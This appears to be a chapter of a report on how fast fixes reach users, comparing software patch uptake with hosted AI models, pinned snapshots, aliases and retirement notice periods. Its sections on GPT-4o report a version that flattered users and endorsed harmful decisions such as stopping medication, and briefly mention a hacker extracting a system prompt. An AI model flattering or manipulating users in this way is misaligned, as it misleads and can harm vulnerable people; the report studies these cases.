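Uptake rises when one party can install a patch on many machines without waiting for each user, as happens with automatic updates on phones and personal computers. Rescorla's study predates the wide use of such updates on servers, but some of the servers he studied belonged to hosting companies that ran them for many customers, so one of his comparisons isolates much the same effect. He grouped the servers by shared block of internet addresses and looked at each group on day 27.

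| Servers in the same address block | Number of servers | Still vulnerable on day 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 673 | 71% |
| 5–15 | 46 | 50% |
| 15–30 | 69 | 33% |
| The largest host, Verio | 69 | 15% |

Uptake was 85 per cent at Verio and 29 per cent among the smallest operators. Verio updated its servers around the thirteenth day, and the overall curve has a clear step at that point. There is another step a week earlier, when another host, SecureSites, updated its servers.

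This evidence is limited because an address block is only a rough guide to who runs a server, and some customers of hosting companies manage their own machines. The large hosts may also have employed more skilled staff, which would have helped whatever method they used. Central control also leaves every customer who relies on a host exposed if that host fails to act, as happened with Alabanza, which had not responded at all by day 27.

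Many organisations still prefer to test patches before letting them install automatically, because a patch can introduce new faults, as the first OpenSSL patch did when it made servers easy to crash. Even so, administrators who installed that patch at once were better off, because the fault it fixed could give an attacker control of the whole server, while the new one could interrupt its service.

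Lohn and Jackson consider a technology that cuts the average delay in installing patches to a fifth of its current length (β = 5/144 in the simple model). This would raise uptake after 59 days from 34 to 87 per cent. They found that a cut of this size would protect systems more than a technology that wrote patches instantly, because software makers already write most patches quickly. In the data they used, 78 per cent of vulnerabilities had a patch before they became public.

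### Patches that pass through intermediaries

Programmers build new software largely out of existing components. When the maker of a component fixes a fault, everyone whose product includes that component has to adopt the new version and release an update before the product's users can install the fix. Each step adds delay. Developers who build on someone else's AI model are in a similar position.

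Google develops Android, but the system includes the Linux kernel, which a separate community maintains, and many Android phones contain chips and software from Qualcomm. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) covers 2,470 vulnerabilities from Google's monthly security bulletins between August 2015 and January 2019. For vulnerabilities in other makers' code, it compares the date the maker recorded its fix with the date Google published the fix for Android. On average, Google published fixes 307.8 days after Qualcomm recorded them and 324.9 days after Linux developers did.

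After Google publishes its bulletin, manufacturers such as Samsung and LG issue bulletins for their own phones, and users then have to install the update. If uptake after Google's bulletin followed the 100-day half-life, half of the phones would have a Qualcomm fix about 408 days after Qualcomm wrote it. The repaired code could be available for an attacker to study for most of that time. The averages may overstate the usual delay, because Google began publishing bulletins only in August 2015 and the early ones may have cleared a backlog of old fixes. They also describe Android as it was seven or more years ago.

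An intermediary can also stop passing patches on. Google introduced Android 4.4 and 4.4.4 about eight months apart, but its security updates for 4.4 ended 22 months earlier than those for 4.4.4. Farhang and colleagues think that many of the faults Google patched in newer versions were probably also present in older versions that no longer received updates. In January 2019, two very old versions, Froyo and Gingerbread, still made up 0.27 per cent of Android devices. More than a billion devices were in use, so at least 2.7 million phones had no prospect of being patched.

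Software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse, have even longer chains. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million releases in Maven Central, a public store of Java libraries. Only 1 per cent contained a known vulnerability in their own code, but another 46.8 per cent depended, directly or through other releases, on one that did. On average, about 18,000 releases used a vulnerable library directly, and about 143,000 used it through one intermediate release. Struts, which Equifax failed to patch, is a library of this kind.

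These numbers overstate the danger in some respects. A program that includes a faulty library may never use the faulty part, and many of the releases in the store are old ones that few people still run. Ul Haq and colleagues also found that developers tend to prefer releases without known vulnerabilities, though some keep using releases that have them. Vulnerabilities stayed in a library for about 1,700 days on average before a release removed them, but this includes the years before anyone discovered them, so it is not an exposure window in the sense used here.

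Przymus and colleagues searched the public records of open-source projects for changes that mentioned a particular vulnerability, and measured how long each project took to finish dealing with it once it was public. Users can install a project's fix only after this delay. The median was 34 days, and one vulnerability in five was still unresolved after 150 days. Projects with more than 1,000 contributors had a median of 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 days for smaller projects. The real delays are longer, because the researchers left out every case that took more than a year.

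### How fast attackers now move

Slow patching did less harm when attackers were slow as well. Using records from a public archive of attack code, Lohn and Jackson estimated the share of vulnerabilities for which someone had developed a working attack t days after disclosure:

$$E(t) = 0.135\, t^{0.349}\, e^{-0.00079t}$$

The estimated chance that an exploit exists is 13 per cent after one day and 43 per cent after 30. Multiplying this by the share of systems without a patch gives the share that an attacker could exploit. For vulnerabilities that became public before a patch existed, that share peaked at 41 per cent after 55 days and was still 8.5 per cent after a year. In the first weeks, then, many unpatched systems were safe only because nobody had yet written an exploit.

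That protection is disappearing. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers are using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities faster, and that the time defenders have to respond has shrunk from months to hours. This is a broad claim from a press release and surely does not hold for every vulnerability. AI is also not the obvious explanation for the rise in breaches, since the incidents ended in October 2025 and, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. But that surge makes the trend toward shorter response times hard to doubt, and it will also give defenders more patches to install.

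If a working attack exists within hours, the share of systems exposed to it is the share without the patch. Lohn and Jackson also modelled this case, in which every system starts out exploitable and only installing patches reduces the number. Uptake in the first day or two then matters most, and it is low in every measurement. The exponential baseline gives an uptake of 0.7 per cent after one day, compared with 16 per cent among Rescorla's administrators, who included an unusually prompt group.

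## Hosted models: pinned versions and fixes made on the server

The provider of a hosted model runs every copy, so it can give users a fix the day it is ready. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within about two days of recognising the problem. Fixes may take longer to reach businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API, because they can pin an older version.

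### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. One screenshot described in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) appeared to show ChatGPT praising a user for deciding to come off medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

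OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day.

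OpenAI therefore used two kinds of fix. It first changed the system prompt, a server-side safeguard that it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, describes this change as a temporary fix until the older model was back in place. OpenAI then replaced the weights gradually to keep the service stable.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Those who opened it that weekend all got the fix at the same time, without having to install anything or read a notice. This is the best argument for hosting. In Rescorla's study of OpenSSL, by contrast, servers stayed vulnerable if their administrators did nothing.

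The rollback was quick partly because OpenAI already had a better version to restore and did not have to train anything. The same was true in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In both cases, an update introduced the fault. If a researcher discovers a fault that has been in every version for a year, the provider has no clean version to restore and must first make one.

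Central control had also let the faulty update reach everyone in about a day. Most results from OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

It is less clear whether the update reached API customers. Both of OpenAI's accounts discuss only ChatGPT, and its release notes for 25 and 29 April do not mention the API. But OpenAI's release notes do not always mention API changes. The note for the GPT-5.3 Instant update of 16 March 2026, for example, does not mention the API, although OpenAI's API *Changelog* shows that the company moved the matching API alias to the new version on the same day. In 2025 the API had a similar alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI had used to offer the GPT-4o update of March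 2025. Customers who used that alias in April may well have received the sycophantic version and then the rollback.

Customers who had pinned a dated snapshot of GPT-4o almost certainly received neither. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists three such snapshots, all from 2024. Pinning protected these customers from a bad update, but it would also have kept them from receiving a good one.

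### How a model's name determines which version answers

Every request to OpenAI's API names a model. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI redirected gpt-realtime-mini, the alias for a small voice model, to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Applications that requested the alias then got the December version, while those that requested gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 kept the October one. OpenAI pointed anyone who still needed the October version to its dated name.

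Even customers who relied on the alias waited 29 days for the December snapshot. OpenAI released it on 15 December, but until the alias moved, customers had to request it by its full name. If it had contained an urgent fix, alias customers who took no action would have had a 29-day exposure window.

Some aliases lag much further behind, since an alias lets the provider move customers to newer weights but does not require it to. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's table shows the alias gpt-4o pointing to a snapshot from August 2024, although OpenAI had released a newer one on 20 November 2024. The table also includes a model from June 2025, so the alias had been out of date for more than six months when the table was made.

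The alias chat-latest, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, is at the other extreme. It points to a recent model from ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A fix to ChatGPT's main model would probably reach this alias sooner than any other model name. However, OpenAI suggests chat-latest for testing recent improvements and recommends other models for production (live use by customers).

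| Name in the request | What OpenAI did | When the customer gets new weights |
|---|---|---|
| chat-latest | Changed the model four times between late May and early October 2026 | At each change |
| gpt-realtime-mini | Moved the alias on 13 January 2026 | 29 days after the new snapshot came out |
| gpt-4o | Left the alias on an August 2024 snapshot until at least June 2025 | Only when OpenAI moves the alias |
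| gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 | Kept the snapshot available under its dated name | Only when the customer changes the name |

An alias may also cover only one generation of models. OpenAI updated gpt-5.2-chat-latest on 10 February 2026, then released the next generation on 3 March as gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Customers who kept using the 5.2 alias did not move to the new generation. OpenAI later announced that both aliases would stop working on 10 August, so an application could have kept using the 5.2 alias for 160 days after its successor appeared.

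These arrangements give new weights a different uptake curve from an ordinary patch. Suppose that a share *a* of the affected traffic uses an alias and the rest uses pinned snapshots. If nobody on the alias switches by hand, uptake is

$$U(t) = a\,A(t) + (1-a)\,M(t)$$

A(t) is 0 until the provider moves the alias and 1 from then on. M(t) is the share of pinned traffic whose owners have switched to the new name by day t. Suppose 60 per cent of traffic uses the alias, and the provider moves it on day 29, when the owners of a tenth of the pinned traffic have already switched. Uptake then jumps from about 4 per cent to 64 per cent in a day. The remaining 36 per cent depends on individual customers' decisions, as with a patch. These percentages are illustrative, since OpenAI does not give the share of pinned traffic in its changelog or release notes.

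OpenAI has sometimes given notice before moving an alias. In November 2023, it stated in its documentation that gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to a new snapshot from 11 December, as quoted in the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). Customers had about five weeks to test the new version or pin the old one. Such notice makes upgrades safer for applications, but when an upgrade fixes a dangerous fault, everyone on the alias remains exposed until the switch.

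According to *Managing Model Versions*, a guide from the software vendor Pay-i, Anthropic and Google's Vertex AI also offer aliases, while Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock typically use specific version identifiers. If this is still true, customers of Azure OpenAI and Bedrock, which are cloud services that resell other companies' models, stay on a pinned version unless they or the reseller arrange an upgrade. The guide is a secondary source and does not describe each service's upgrade settings.

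### Fixes that pass through a pinned name

A provider can still change the system around a pinned model, including its filters, its hidden instructions and the software that runs it. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster for API customers and said that the weights were unchanged.

OpenAI has also repaired faults without giving the model a new name. On 13 March 2026 it fixed a small bug in the way GPT-5.4 processed images, and told customers, "No action is required." On 25 September it fixed a more noticeable image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and recommended that customers who used images rerun their tests and retry any affected work. In both notices, OpenAI did not ask anyone to switch to a new version or say whether every dated snapshot received the repair.

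A new filter against dangerous requests can also protect customers who have pinned an old snapshot if it covers their traffic, but it is hard to establish whether it does. OpenAI blocks some API requests, and in June 2026 it gave customers a dashboard that shows them. But it does not state in its changelog whether each new safeguard also covers older models. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced "misalignment monitoring", which checks for potential problems during long tasks and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI listed the monitoring among the changes that customers should consider when moving to Astra, and said that it applied to supported requests through the Responses API. It did not mention requests to earlier models. The monitoring's inclusion in this list suggests that many customers did not have it before they moved, but OpenAI may have extended it to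 other models without announcing this.

It is similarly unclear whether safeguards that OpenAI introduced in its own app reached companies using its API. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. ChatGPT already used a router, a system that chooses which model answers, to send sensitive parts of conversations to models that handled them better. In the release note, OpenAI said the update was reaching ChatGPT users and did not mention the API. A company that built a companionship app on an older GPT-5 snapshot may have had neither the retrained model nor the router, even though its users could be just as vulnerable.

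Resellers add another step. OpenAI's models have been available through Amazon Bedrock since June 2026, and OpenAI says the supported models and features vary by region. OpenAI does not say in its changelog whether safeguards on its own API also apply on Bedrock. A customer who cares about a particular safeguard would have to ask OpenAI and Amazon or test for it.

Testing is difficult because outsiders can rarely see what has changed. Michaelov and colleagues found that nearly all closed models in chat interfaces have a hidden, undocumented system prompt, and that providers generally don't document their filters either. Fortune (2025) reported that after the GPT-4o rollback, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and compared the versions from before and after. Customers should not have to rely on extracted prompts to find out whether a fault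 is gone.

Filters also cannot fix some faults. A classifier can block a request for help with a cyberattack, but it cannot make a model write correct code, and blocking every flattering answer would make a chatbot useless. A system prompt can steer the model towards better answers, as OpenAI tried to do in April 2025. But a change to ChatGPT's prompt does not affect applications whose developers supply their own instructions through the API. For those applications, fixing a fault in the model's general behaviour usually requires new weights, which they do not receive while pinned to an older version.

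Pinning also doesn't protect customers from mistakes on the server, which can worsen results even when the model name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on certain questions in ChatGPT, and unintentionally lowered the setting meant for the hardest ones as well. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Anthropic had more serious trouble with Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own review, which found three bugs. One misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

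### Why careful developers pin

OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that a model's response to the same prompt may change between snapshots, and says that the best way to get consistent behaviour is to pin a version and run tests on the application. Developers who pin a version do so because a model that is better on average can still be worse at their task.

If an old model passes 800 of 1,000 test tasks and its successor passes 850, the new model may pass 110 tasks that the old one failed but fail 60 that the old one passed. Echterhoff and colleagues call such failures "negative flips", according to Chishti and colleagues. The 60 losses are not visible in the overall gain of 50 tasks, but a business whose application depends mainly on those 60 tasks would be right to refuse the upgrade.

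The best-known measurements of changes between versions come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues report that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Michaelov and colleagues note that both models' results on a test of whether a number was prime varied by up to 60 per cent between the two dates.

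A correct program with a sentence of explanation in front of it would fail the first test, so these figures do not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But the same answer would also break an application that runs it automatically, so the application's developer has good reason to care. The two papers also differ on what had changed. Chishti and colleagues say the drop occurred without any change of version, while Michaelov and colleagues refer to separate March and June versions. If Michaelov and colleagues are right, developers who had pinned the March version would have avoided the drop for as long as OpenAI kept that version available.

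Chishti and colleagues looked for similar problems in seven more recent Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about three kinds of programming work and ran each one three to five times. The models' code for databases and user login remained fairly stable, but the models had more trouble with JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra information, Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. A person could easily correct these mistakes, but software that expects an exact format may stop working.

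The researchers carried out this small study by hand and report examples, not failure rates. They used Claude's web interface, which does not show the exact model version. In one case, Sonnet 4's code passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a hidden change on the server. The difference could also have been chance, since the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

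Scientists also have reason to pin versions, because others can check their findings about a model's behavior only if they can use the same model. Michaelov and colleagues argue that providers would have to let researchers choose an exact version, commit to keeping it available for a reasonable period and give assurances that it had not changed. They know of no provider that does all of this. Pinned snapshots give researchers part of what they need, which they would lose if a provider quickly moved everyone to new weights for safety reasons.

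Chishti and colleagues propose that developers set written standards and adopt a new model only if it meets them. A company whose tool writes code might require that 95 per cent of the tool's database programs pass their tests, that all of its JSON be valid and that none of its code contain a known security weakness. If an update failed any of these requirements, a person would review it while the old model stayed in use. This closely resembles testing a patch before installing it and has the same drawback, which is that the exposure window stays open while the tests run, and for longer if the new model fails them.

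The choice is harder with a model than with many patches because a snapshot combines all of its changes in one set of weights. A software maker can often release a small security patch separately from new features, but a customer who wants a new snapshot's safer behaviour also has to accept its new writing style and its new mistakes. The combined effect of the changes is hard to predict, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Its GPT-4o update included new ways of using people's feedback and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The short prefix that Arif and colleagues propose could deliver a safety fix without the rest of an upgrade, though it also changes the model's answers and so needs testing.

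Sometimes the fix itself breaks the application. Chishti and colleagues count more frequent refusals of previously supported requests as a form of harmful drift. In their tests, Haiku 3.5 produced JSON for a prompt with missing data, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. The empty result may have been the better answer, but a test of compatibility with the old model would record it as a failure. Developers who test carefully could therefore reject an update because it is safer, especially if their tests check whether the application still works but don't check for the fault the provider meant to fix.

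The provider can always override this choice because it runs the old snapshot too. Microsoft could not switch off unpatched copies of Windows 7 in 2017, but OpenAI can stop serving a dangerous model whenever it judges that the danger outweighs the disruption to customers. Without an emergency, it has often delayed that decision. In August 2026, OpenAI's API reference still listed two GPT-4o snapshots from 2024, six months after the company had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

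## Retiring old models: notice, delay and late migration

A provider retires a hosted model by refusing further requests for it. Customers who pinned that model then have to move to another, even if they have not finished testing one. Retirement therefore ends exposure to the old model's faults for customers who never chose a newer, corrected model. Providers usually announce the date in advance. The length of the notice affects how many applications break and how long people keep using a model with known faults.

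### Notice rules

Old models are expensive to keep. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that each extra model also needs customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after releasing them.

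The table gives the rules in OpenAI's documentation of November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* of October 2026 and Google's *Gemini deprecations* of June 2026.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, sometimes only two weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
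| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | For each active model, a date before which Anthropic does not expect to retire it |
| Google | None stated | The earliest possible date for many models, with the exact date to follow |

Anthropic used to give more notice before retiring a model. In a 2024 version of *Model Deprecations*, it promised six months' notice for most models, and at least a year of availability from launch. In June 2025, it announced the retirement of Claude 3 Opus with 189 days' notice. Every retirement date it has set since August 2025 has come with 60 to 114 days' notice.

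OpenAI has not always kept to its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from the API on 14 January 2027. That gave users of these generally available models 92 days' notice. OpenAI gave no reason, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) on the technology website Digital Matters. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

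Google can also postpone a model's retirement. In April 2026, it listed 17 June as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a third-party copy in Nekro Agent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections*. By June, Google had changed the date to 16 October.

A model can also remain available after its official retirement. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

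### How late customers migrate

The best evidence on how customers respond comes from *When the Model Retires*. Kim (2026) studied applications on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date and a short message. Kim searched for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of those, 3,933 concerned retirements that had already happened, so Kim could measure whether the change came before or after the shutdown.

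Two researchers checked 300 of the matched commits by hand and judged only 62 per cent to be genuine migrations. Many of the others updated a list of models, moved to the named model instead of away from it, or just mentioned it. These false matches made up a larger share of commits before the shutdown than after it, so the raw figure of 72 per cent late is too low. If, for example, 70 per cent of the late commits and 40 per cent of the early ones were genuine, every 100 commits would include about 50 genuine late migrations and 11 genuine early ones, and the late share would be 82 per cent. Those rates are illustrative, but Kim's full correction also gives 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

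The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late migrations, 9 per cent came within a week of the shutdown and 55 per cent within three months.

The hand-checked sample shows evidence of failure in fewer than half of the late applications, although Kim's abstract says they had already started to fail. The two researchers classified 40 per cent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live application, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown and 14 per cent as tidying of model lists. This suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations repaired something a retirement had broken. The true share may be higher, because programmers do not always mention a breakdown.

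Some applications failed without anyone noticing. In 8 per cent of the genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error behind an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer. One dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Hidden errors could be dangerous if the retired model was a safeguard. An application that let content through whenever its moderation check returned an error would have lost its filter when OpenAI retired its text-moderation models in October 2025.

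Kim also compared retirements with different notice periods. The shares below are the uncorrected ones.

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | 179 | 81% |
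| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim calls notice length the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. In a regression on individual commits, multiplying the notice by about 2.7 cut the odds of migrating late by 74 to 78 per cent, or 61 to 65 per cent for each doubling. But this estimate seems to depend heavily on the Assistants API, for which Kim gives a late share of 13 or 14 per cent. For the other events in the table, the pooled late share is 86 per cent after notices of 60 to 76 days and 78 per cent after 179 to 234 days, a modest improvement for roughly three times the notice. The Assistants API was a set of tools for building assistants, not a model, and customers had to rewrite code to leave it. Kim acknowledges that this may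 have encouraged them to plan ahead.

A shutdown date that might be postponed seems to have little effect on when programmers migrate. In early March 2026, Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Between February and July, programmers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move away from it, with no rush before either date or after the shutdown. By contrast, migrations ran at 25 times their earlier rate in the week after three of Anthropic's retirements.

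The work of migrating does not explain the delay. In 94 per cent of migrations, programmers had to edit the source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. But most of the applications only sent prompts to a model, and their median change added six lines. The median was 63 lines for applications that let a model use tools and 155 for those that searched a collection of documents. It was 693 for fine-tuned applications, of which there were only 62, because a tuned model has to be rebuilt on the new base. In the hand-checked cases, the medians for these three heavier types were between 224 and 411 lines. The heavier applications were no more likely to migrate on time, and neither were the more popular projects. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through two or more retirements. They were late 73 per cent of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, though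 they fixed the problem sooner at the later ones.

More likely, many developers did not know about the retirement in time. In several commit messages, developers describe learning of it from an error. Providers send their warnings to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has since left, much as Equifax's alert did not reach the one developer who needed it. Other people use a model through an intermediary and may not know which model it is. Make, a company that links apps into automated workflows, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two Claude models would fail. OpenAI's API now gives a model's shutdown date in a form that software can check automatically, which should help developers who set up such a check.

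Kim studied only public code, so the results may not apply to large companies, which often have staff to watch for retirement notices. The search could find only commits that named the retired model, so it missed people who migrated early without saying so and abandoned projects that never migrated. One of the search terms was an error message, which favoured late repairs. Pinned snapshots were rarely the stated cause of a breakdown. The two researchers agreed on only 6 such cases among 118 genuine migrations. Kim measured broken applications and did not examine whether an old model's faults harmed anyone while it was still running.

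### Outage or exposure

Software that an organisation patches late keeps working but remains vulnerable. Windows XP ran in hospital scanners for years after Microsoft stopped issuing patches, and in the Qualys data 9 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities stayed open with little prospect of repair. When a provider retires an AI model, customers of its ordinary API who haven't migrated are left with an application that doesn't work, but the old model's faults can no longer hurt anyone through it. The retirement date therefore sets the length of the exposure window for customers who wait.

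Suppose that a provider releases a corrected model and retires the old one R days later, and that a customer is ready to migrate on day m. Then

$$\text{exposure} = \min(m, R), \qquad \text{outage} = \max(0,\, m - R)$$

A customer's days of exposure and days of outage always add up to m, the number of days until the customer is ready to move. A customer who is ready on day 100 has 60 days of exposure and 40 of outage if the old model lasts 60 days, or 100 days of exposure and no outage if it lasts six months. Unless longer notice changes when customers are ready, each extra day of notice replaces one day of outage with one day of exposure for every customer who has not yet moved.

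Longer notice may also lead customers to start later. Suppose a provider announces a model's retirement on the day it releases the fix, and the model has 100 customers. With 60 days' notice, Kim's figure for Anthropic suggests that about 89 will be late, but nobody will be exposed for more than 60 days. With a year's notice, perhaps 13 will be late, as with the Assistants API. If the other 87 migrate after six months on average, which is a guess, the mean exposure for all 100 is about 206 days. The longer notice prevents most of the outages but more than triples the mean exposure. That exposure matters only if the old model has a fault that could do harm.

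Providers rarely announce a retirement on the day they release a better model. GPT-5's first API snapshot dates from 7 August 2025, and the last GPT-4o snapshots are due to retire on 14 January 2027. If GPT-5 fixed a fault in GPT-4o, a customer who waited until the retirement date to switch would be exposed to that fault for 525 days. Only the last 92 of those days fall within the notice period, so the length of the exposure depended much more on when OpenAI announced the retirement than on how much notice it gave.

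Customers also have to move to a better model. Some who left GPT-4 Turbo preview moved to GPT-4o, which was already old. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements when it shut the preview down in March 2026, but has since announced that it will retire both. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) says that requests for GPT-5 will return an error from 11 December.

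A provider can avoid both an outage and further exposure by sending requests for the old name to the new model. Google planned to do this from 3 December 2026 for a video model, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for standard deployments of GPT-4o on its cloud from 9 March 2026 but gave other types of deployment until October, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI moved existing GPT-5.2 conversations to the matching GPT-5.5 model when it retired GPT-5.2, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). The drawback is that an application suddenly runs on a model its developer has not tested, and without an error the developer may not notice the change.

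### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

Kim describes OpenAI's model retirement scheduled for 23 October 2026 as the largest to date. OpenAI announced it on 22 April, 184 days ahead. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted eleven base models and six fine-tuned ones on the list, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. The oldest GPT-4 snapshot among them dated from June 2023, so customers could pin it for more than three years.

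Four days after the shutdown date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had taken the models out of service and that applications with the old names in their code needed changing. By November, OpenAI had removed the models from its list of upcoming retirements. Kim's data stop in September, so they don't show how many customers migrated late. Many probably did, because between 59 and 97 per cent were late when OpenAI gave about six months' notice of earlier retirements.

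Some customers may have misread the announcement. OpenAI's documentation page still included a two-sentence assurance from 2023 that a retirement would not affect fine-tuned models. Digital Matters points out that this applied only to earlier retirements, but a customer searching the page for "fine-tuned" could easily have found it first. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in its August 2026 version, also listed one GPT-4 preview twice, once among models that OpenAI had shut down in March and once among those it planned to shut down in October. Other GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models stayed in service after 23 October, so customers had to check the exact name of the model they used.

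### GPT-4o and the gap between ChatGPT and the API

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users who valued the older model's tone objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move uses such as creative work to another model. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages.

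By then GPT-4o had been at the centre of a series of lawsuits over self-harm and delusions among its users. It also still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in Greek by Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. The lawsuits' allegations do not establish that the model caused these harms, but OpenAI had known since April 2025 that one version was dangerously sycophantic. Its decision to restore the model gave subscribers about six more months with it.

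OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users, while TechCrunch calculated 800,000 from 800 million weekly users. Even 100,000 is a large number of people if the model was harming some of them.

People seldom put off a software patch because they like the fault it fixes, but some GPT-4o users objected to losing the warm, agreeable manner that others considered dangerous. VentureBeat describes one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is plausible for some users, but it is unfair to those who wanted to keep the model because they wrote better with it.

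OpenAI has withdrawn models from ChatGPT much sooner than from the API. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 but said the change did not affect the API, where the model still had no retirement date on 1 December.

| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
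| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 107 |
| GPT-4o, last snapshots | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 335 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 386 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | No date announced | – |

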